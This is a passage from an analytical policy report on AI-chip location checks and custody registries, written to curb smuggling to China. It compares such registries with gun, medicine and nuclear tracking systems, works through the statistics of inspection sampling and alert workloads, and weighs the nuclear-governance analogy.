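Foster has an interest in the bill, and an informal remark is weak evidence. Nvidia's own product is better evidence, because a company that already offers location checks for more than 100,000 chips can hardly call them impossible. But these customers agreed to install the software, so their use of it shows little about how well the technology works against an owner who wants to fake a chip's location. The objection that location checks are "infeasible" now looks wrong for newer chips, though it is still partly right to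 call them "untested".

Sceptics also doubt the value of the information. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that the bill does not reflect how companies build, deploy and move chips. Location alone is a poor guide to how chips are used, as the rented chips in Malaysia show. For supporters, it is enough that location data can expose discrepancies. An exporter who registers chips in Johor cannot easily explain why they respond quickly to signals from a server in Shenzhen.

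IAPS also makes a commercial argument for the checks. If the United States could verify where chips are, it might have less need for export bans or licence requirements covering whole countries, and honest buyers in Malaysia could then get chips more easily. American officials would have to trust the results enough to relax other rules, and the Act does not require them to relax any.

### Privacy and foreign customers

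Some critics fear that the American government would use the system for surveillance. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and notify officials only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that agencies would not receive the data in real time. It also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the American government to read messages. The comparison is poor because a landmark server does not need to read the data a chip is processing.

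The assurance about who holds the data is weaker. CSET prefers a centralised system and suggests BIS itself as one of the bodies that could keep the list of intended locations. An approximate location reveals little about a large data centre, whose address is often public, but a list of how many chips each company has at each site would be commercially valuable, and foreign governments might regard it as sensitive. CSET's certified third party could limit access, much as the EU's rules stop the operators of its medicine databases from browsing companies' records.

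Foreign buyers may distrust the chips regardless of the bill's wording. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown capabilities in its H20 chip, according to Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. The regulator attributed the claim to unnamed American experts. Transformer reports that Nvidia worries about losing overseas customers' trust and, as a result, market share.

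This is a real commercial risk, especially if buyers can get comparable chips without tracking. But Nvidia weakened the objection in November 2026 when it decided to require Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds, because any lost trust is now partly a result of its own policy. A law covering every American designer would at least prevent customers from avoiding the checks by switching to another American designer.

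### Who would follow up the leads?

BIS may not have the staff to use what it learns. Avellar writes that, as of July 2026, the bureau's relatively small budget and outdated technology made it hard to use even its existing checks. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar thinks this amount would not fully solve the problem.

A timing system could create a lot of work for BIS. If it covered a million chips and 0.1% of them failed to respond on a given day because of repairs or network faults, BIS would have to account for 1,000 chips. Many would probably be at the same few sites, so BIS might need to make dozens of phone calls rather than open 1,000 investigations. Without staff to make those calls, BIS could collect records of suspicious activity but fail to act on them in time, as the DEA did during the opioid epidemic.

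Avellar suggests that BIS accredit private auditors to carry out some of the checks, a system that does not yet exist. This would add capacity quickly, but if exporters chose and paid the auditors, the auditors might be reluctant to report a valuable customer. BIS would have to inspect some sites itself to check the auditors' work. Nvidia's Huang also now says, in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and he calls for industry and government to work together.

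## Which registry features would work for AI chips

Most features proposed for an AI chip registry have long been used to track guns, medicines or nuclear material. The table compares those systems with the scattered records that companies keep on chips today.

| System | Tracked item | Who holds the records | What triggers a check | Best performance figure and its denominator | Main leak | Typical falsification |
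|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guns | Each gun | Makers and dealers; ATF for closed dealers | Police recover a gun | Traces that reached a buyer: 75.5% of all traces in fiscal year 2024 | Resale after the first buyer | A straw purchaser poses as the real buyer |
| US controlled drugs | Quantities shipped | The DEA | A suspicious order or an investigation | Estimated diversion of oxycodone: 0.69% of the 2026 quota | Prescribing and dispensing | A wholesaler leaves out suspicious orders |
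| US medicine packages | Each package | Every firm that trades it | A firm or the FDA doubts a package | Accurate data: 98.5% of items at the median wholesaler surveyed | Bottles bought from patients | A false sales history |
| EU medicine packs | Each pack | National repositories | A pharmacy dispenses the pack | Packs decommissioned: 90% of those dispensed in December 2025 | Unscanned packs and illegal online sales | A code copied from a genuine pack |
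| Nuclear material | Items, or measured amounts | Operators, governments and the IAEA | A yearly inventory or an inspection | Expected measurement error: 0.2% to 1% of the material in a plant's balance | Undeclared material and sites | An incomplete declaration |
| AI chips | Chips, or the servers that hold them | Designers, server makers and data centres, separately | A seller's review or a criminal investigation | Estimated smuggling to China: 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 | Front companies | A false end user |

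Most of these performance figures cannot be compared. The gun figure covers only guns that police recovered and tried to trace. The two medicine figures describe the quality of wholesalers' data and how often pharmacies scan. The nuclear figure is a measurement error, which exists even if nobody has taken anything. A system could do well on any of these measures and still fail to prevent many diversions.

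Only the oxycodone and chip figures estimate diversion, and even those two are hard to compare. The DEA divided one year's diversion by one year's production, measured by weight, while Epoch AI divided the chips smuggled over several years by all the AI computing power in the world. Epoch AI's estimate also relies partly on an assumption that about a quarter of smuggling has come to light, whereas the DEA made no allowance for unreported thefts. Applying the same assumption to oxycodone would raise its figure to about 2.8%, almost the same as the chip figure, but nobody knows whether the assumption is right for either.

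The reasons why a feature worked or failed are therefore a better guide than the scores.

### Identifiers and reports of each sale

A serial number is useful if the maker puts one on every item and criminals cannot easily remove or copy it. Criminals remove serial numbers from guns and copy those on medicine packs, as they did with fake Ozempic pens. A chip that cryptographically signs its replies is much harder to imitate, though the registry would have weaker evidence for older chips such as the H100.

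A chip registry should also start with fewer gaps than gun records have, because people can assemble ghost guns at home but only a few factories can make advanced chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors could watch those factories. Instruments on the machines would record output, purchase records would reveal extra materials, and monitors at the gates would check for undeclared shipments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds random visits to check that production lines are not making unregistered chips. All of this requires the host government's consent. Taiwan might well agree, but China would have little reason to open its own factories without a treaty that gave it something in return.

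Transfer reports worked best in the nuclear system, where the IAEA compares the sender's report with the receiver's, and worst for guns that private owners resell. Chips are easier to follow than guns because companies trade them in bulk, usually only a few times. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a registry of owners and locations, updated at every sale, as highly feasible in less than a year. That seems right for building the registry, but it leaves open whether companies would report honestly.

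*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes holding the latest recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, which would give a company that sold its chips a reason to report the sale quickly. The incentive is weaker when the buyer is a shell company, which can accept the responsibility and disappear. Sellers would probably check their buyers more carefully if they shared liability for a year or two after the sale.

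### A central repository

The EU's repositories are useful because pharmacies have to query them before dispensing a pack, whereas the DEA's database did not hold up any shipments. A chip registry needs a similar compulsory check. For example, a server maker could be barred from shipping until the registry confirmed that the buyer held a licence and had named a real site. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that without routine verification, a chain-of-custody system may become "symbolic rather than operational".

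Companies that do not want Washington to hold a full list of their chips could keep most of it sealed. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a scheme in which an owner commits to a set of records and a random draw decides which ones it must reveal. If each record has a 10% chance of being drawn, the sample has a better than 99% chance of including at least one bad record when there are fifty, but only a 10% chance when there is one.

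Opening only a random sample of registry entries would be too weak a check for plutonium, where one missing can might matter a great deal. It is more reasonable for chips, because a single stolen chip is not much of a threat. However, investigators who recover a smuggled chip will want to look up its number, and the sample may not have included that entry, so they would need a separate right to open it.

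Governments have accepted more sensitive disclosures than an AI chip registry would require. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to reveal where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases.

### Counting a sample of the chips

Physical counts work when inspectors start from an independent list and can tell whether each item is the one listed. Chips also have an advantage over plutonium in solution, because inspectors can count them exactly.

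Inspectors do not have to count everything. Suppose 1% of the chips in a large registry are missing from their recorded sites. If inspectors pick 300 entries at random, the chance that every one of those chips is present is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

They therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. That chance depends heavily on the share that is missing and very little on the size of the registry, as long as the registry is much larger than the sample.

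| Share of chips missing | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a substitute. If the owner has filled every gap with a dummy and inspectors notice only half of the dummies, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78%. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that US prosecutors accuse the Supermicro group of using fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. With newer chips, inspectors could identify dummies by having each chip sign a random number while they watched, which a dummy could not do.

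The sample also has to be spread over all the sites, which is expensive. For example, a million chips might be split equally among 100 data centres, with all 10,000 missing chips from the same one. To check 300 chips picked at random from the whole list, inspectors would have to visit about 95 sites. Visiting only ten would save money, but even if inspectors checked thousands of chips at each, they would have only a 10% chance of visiting the site with the missing chips. Remote checks are a sensible first step because they can reach every site and help inspectors decide where to go.

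Investigators looking into Megaspeed lacked a list of serial numbers and sites from the chip suppliers, and the right to demand to see each chip on it. With both, a small sample would have been enough. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips were away from their recorded sites, ten randomly chosen entries would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

### Surprise visits in other countries

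Inspections should come at short notice because deception takes time to prepare. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers. The IAEA can sometimes give only two hours' notice, and it would be very hard to stage a site of that size in that time.

But the IAEA can inspect only because states have agreed to let it in, and Iran has shown how much the agency loses when a state stops cooperating. American officials have no general right to inspect a data centre in Malaysia. They can obtain access by making it a condition of the sale, and a recent rule gives them more leverage to do so. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with its headquarters in the United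 States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS could make unannounced visits a condition of each licence.

The host government could still object, and a buyer that already has its chips might refuse to let inspectors in. The buyer would then risk losing future supply, which matters to a company that plans to expand but not to one set up only to pass on a single shipment.

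The cost of inspections looks manageable. Baker roughly calculates that, under a treaty on large-scale AI training, the direct cost would be at most about what states already accept for nuclear inspections.

### Seals and remote monitoring

A seal is useful if nobody needs to open the item between inspections. A can of plutonium may sit untouched for a year, but technicians have to open servers to replace faulty parts. Many seals would be broken for innocent reasons, and inspectors would have to visit to examine them. Seals are better suited to chips in storage or transit, where the delay-based method does not work.

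A daily signed reply from an installed chip can serve much of the same purpose as a seal, but it does not show what the chip is doing. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, memory access and power use, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests adapting these for regulators. The paper also describes a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case that would monitor everything entering and leaving the chip. This processor would be easier to protect physically but would also be a single point of failure.

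Monitoring chip use through built-in features is a longer-term project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that these features offer the most insight into how people use chips, but warns of unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including reliance on suppliers that one side does not trust. Some existing chips might need replacing.

None of these methods finds a chip that is missing from the registry. Particle samples can reveal secret uranium enrichment, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, but chips use a lot of electricity, which might reveal them. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that even 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kW around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Ordinary businesses use much less power at night. In a sample of 796 measured buildings, only six of those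 with a large average load had the flat profile that AI training would produce.

Utilities have found loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that each site used 20–40 kW. The utility compared the electricity it sent down each line with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

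Chips are harder to find if an operator hides them behind a large factory's electricity meter. Investigators would have to visit possible hosts. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios this would take about as many visits as American workplace safety inspectors make now, around 30,000 a year. That is a lot, but not unreasonable for a country enforcing a treaty on its own territory. The method would not help American officials find smuggled chips in China, because they cannot read the meters there.

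### Retired chips and closed companies

A registry can decommission a medicine pack when a pharmacist hands it over, but a chip has no such obvious point. A chip may fail in a data centre, go back to the maker and return to service after a repair.

A registry of AI chips would have many failures to record. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that defects missed in factory tests led to the replacement of about 0.5% of the chips in one large fleet. At that rate, a registry of a million chips would have about 5,000 replacements from this cause alone. Most replaced chips never get a full diagnosis because it costs too much, so requiring a technical explanation for each dead chip would annoy honest companies and lead to many invented explanations. It would be simpler for the owner to report sending the chip back and for the maker to report receiving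 it.

When an owner scraps chips, Baker suggests that inspectors or cameras watch the destruction. Baker also suggests storing the chips until they are obsolete, which would be useless for plutonium, but chips lose value quickly. At the growth rate Parshall uses, a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing power each year, so after four years a new chip would offer about 3.5 times as much for the money. The storage period would still have to be fairly long, since about a third of the smuggled chips in CNAS's model for 2024 were A100s, which Nvidia had introduced in 2020.

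Records also have to outlast the companies that made them. ATF relies on closed dealers' records for almost half of its gun traces. Companies that resell or rent out chips may be short-lived too, and some suspect ones seem to exist for only a few deals. A court in one country cannot easily recover the files of a dissolved company in another. A central registry largely avoids this problem if it receives each record at the time of the sale. If the records stay with the companies, each buyer and seller should have to file a copy elsewhere. Chip records could be kept for a much shorter time than gun records, because few people will want to trace a 30-year-old chip.

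### Eight hundred alerts a day

No registry works without people to follow up its warnings. Suppose a system checks a million chips every day and 0.08% of them raise an alert, the same rate as in the EU's medicine system:

1,000,000 × 0.0008 = 800 alerts a day

The real rate for chips is unknown. If each alert took 15 minutes to resolve, the work would occupy 25 people every day, including weekends, or 400 people if each took four hours. The larger workload would overwhelm BIS, given the limits on its resources that Avellar describes.

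Chips have an advantage over medicine packs because the system can query the same chip again. A network fault may clear by the next morning, while a smuggled chip stays silent or keeps replying too slowly. If 95% of the 800 alerts cleared within a day, 40 false ones would remain. If smugglers diverted 1% of the chips in a year, they would add about 27 real cases a day, so roughly 40% of the remaining alerts would be real, compared with hardly any of the medicine alerts in Europe. Waiting the extra day would do little harm, since a chip stays useful for years.

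Each alert also justifies more of an investigator's time, because a single H100 costs about $30,000 at the prices in Megaspeed's orders, far more than an hour of investigation. Staff must also have the authority to act on what they find. Safe Chain's compliance director found the false histories within months, but the owners kept buying.

### Losing a licence

The threat of losing a licence works if the holder needs the licence to stay in business and the regulator is willing to withdraw it. A pharmacy that loses its DEA registration soon runs out of opioids. The threat is weaker for a data centre because losing access to new chips makes repairs and upgrades harder, but it can keep using its old chips for years.

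The ban also has to cover every supplier, because Megaspeed could still order from a server maker after Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Commerce Department's later blacklisting was broader but still has limits abroad. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that evasion tends to happen in the gaps between countries' rules. People behind a blacklisted company can also open another one. Gilead alleges that one family did this with at least eight pharmacies. Regulators would have to refuse licences to the owners as well as the companies, but front companies hide who their owners are.

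### Chips that people rent

The features above all track the chip, so they do not reveal who rents it. If the owner rented it out, the registry would still show the correct owner and address, and every count would balance. This may be the largest gap, since estimates by ChinaTalk and Epoch AI suggest that Chinese users rent more computing power abroad than smugglers have brought into China. None of the older systems offers a good solution, because people cannot use firearms, medicines or nuclear material remotely over the internet.

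The United States changed its rules in November 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or certain other countries, or have owners there. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, and the rule also covers chips the holder later turns over to such customers.

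This makes the customer's identity legally important, but enforcement depends on what the exporter and the data centre operator know. A registry would need a second set of records showing who rents the chips, how many they use and who ultimately owns the customer. Those records could contain the same false names as today's sales records. A customer might also rent from several unconnected companies and look small to each of them, just as pharmacies that split their orders looked ordinary to every distributor. Somebody would have to add up each customer's rentals across companies, as the DEA can do for pharmacy orders with its central database.

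Ownership can be misleading even inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS investigation that found some Chinese-owned American companies had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A custody registry should record the sales but would miss the leases.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). That would help honest companies that worry about the legal risk of reporting a customer. The DEA's experience suggests voluntary reporting would not be enough, because some drug wholesalers reported almost no suspicious orders even though the law required them to.

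Regulators could also check what the chips are doing instead of who is renting them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a scheme in which chips save snapshots, at random times, of the model they are training, and inspectors examine a sample of chips. If a secret training run used 1% of all the chips and each of those chips had saved a snapshot, inspectors would again need about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. If each chip saved one snapshot on average during the run, about 37% would have saved none by chance, and inspectors would need about 470 checks. These inspections could reveal a large training run even if the customer's name was false. But chip owners would have to let inspectors see how people use their chips, which is much more intrusive than a count.

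### Do the comparisons mislead?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear control is the wrong starting point for three reasons. AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly peaceful uses. It has no ingredient that governments can withhold as effectively as plutonium. Its strategic value grows gradually with performance, whereas even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position. The article adds that efforts to create an "IAEA for AI" take time away from more practical standards.

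AI's uses are overwhelmingly peaceful, which is a good objection to treating it as a weapon but a much weaker one to keeping records of chips. Medicines also have overwhelmingly peaceful uses, and the EU still checks billions of packs a year.

A registry's job is arguably easier for chips because their value grows gradually with their number. Parshall calculates that a training run of 10²⁷ operations, completed within two years, would take roughly 20,000 H100s even under generous assumptions. Losing track of a few hundred chips would therefore be a much less serious failure than losing 8 kg of plutonium from a plant. But today's controls are already doing badly by this measure. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, which would be enough for 33 such runs if one developer could gather them.

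The point about withholding ingredients is the hardest to answer because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, whereas plutonium does not become more potent. Parshall uses a current improvement rate of about three times a year. After two years at that rate, a run that needed 20,000 chips would need only about 2,200, and a sample designed to detect 20,000 missing chips would probably fail to detect 2,200. The registry could therefore become much less useful even if it stayed just as accurate. China's own chip industry may also catch up. A Hoover Institution paper argues that no single jurisdiction can limit what AI can do when the knowledge is public and the computing power is for sale.

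Supporters of the comparison can cite *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works and concludes that the analogy can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. Researchers can use it to borrow vocabulary, learn from past failures and consider a wider range of policies. This argument is persuasive but modest. Iraq's secret nuclear programme, for example, is a good warning about unregistered chips, but it does not show that anyone can find them.

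Baker goes further and argues that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than the verification already achieved in nuclear arms control. The strongest nuclear systems had no known major failures when Baker wrote, while weaker ones repeatedly missed undeclared sites. But some failures may have gone undetected, and there were few serious attempts to cheat. Those systems also had political support that a chip registry lacks. Governments had seen what nuclear weapons could do before they agreed to inspections, and they have no such agreement about AI.

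Baker also observes that every strong nuclear system followed a weaker one, and recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly. Avellar similarly sees export checks as a chance to test methods for a later treaty. Export controls are a reasonable place to begin because they need the consent only of the countries where American companies sell, not of China. But officials could trust the early version too much and miss violations outside the places they are allowed to check, as inspectors in Iraq did before 1991.
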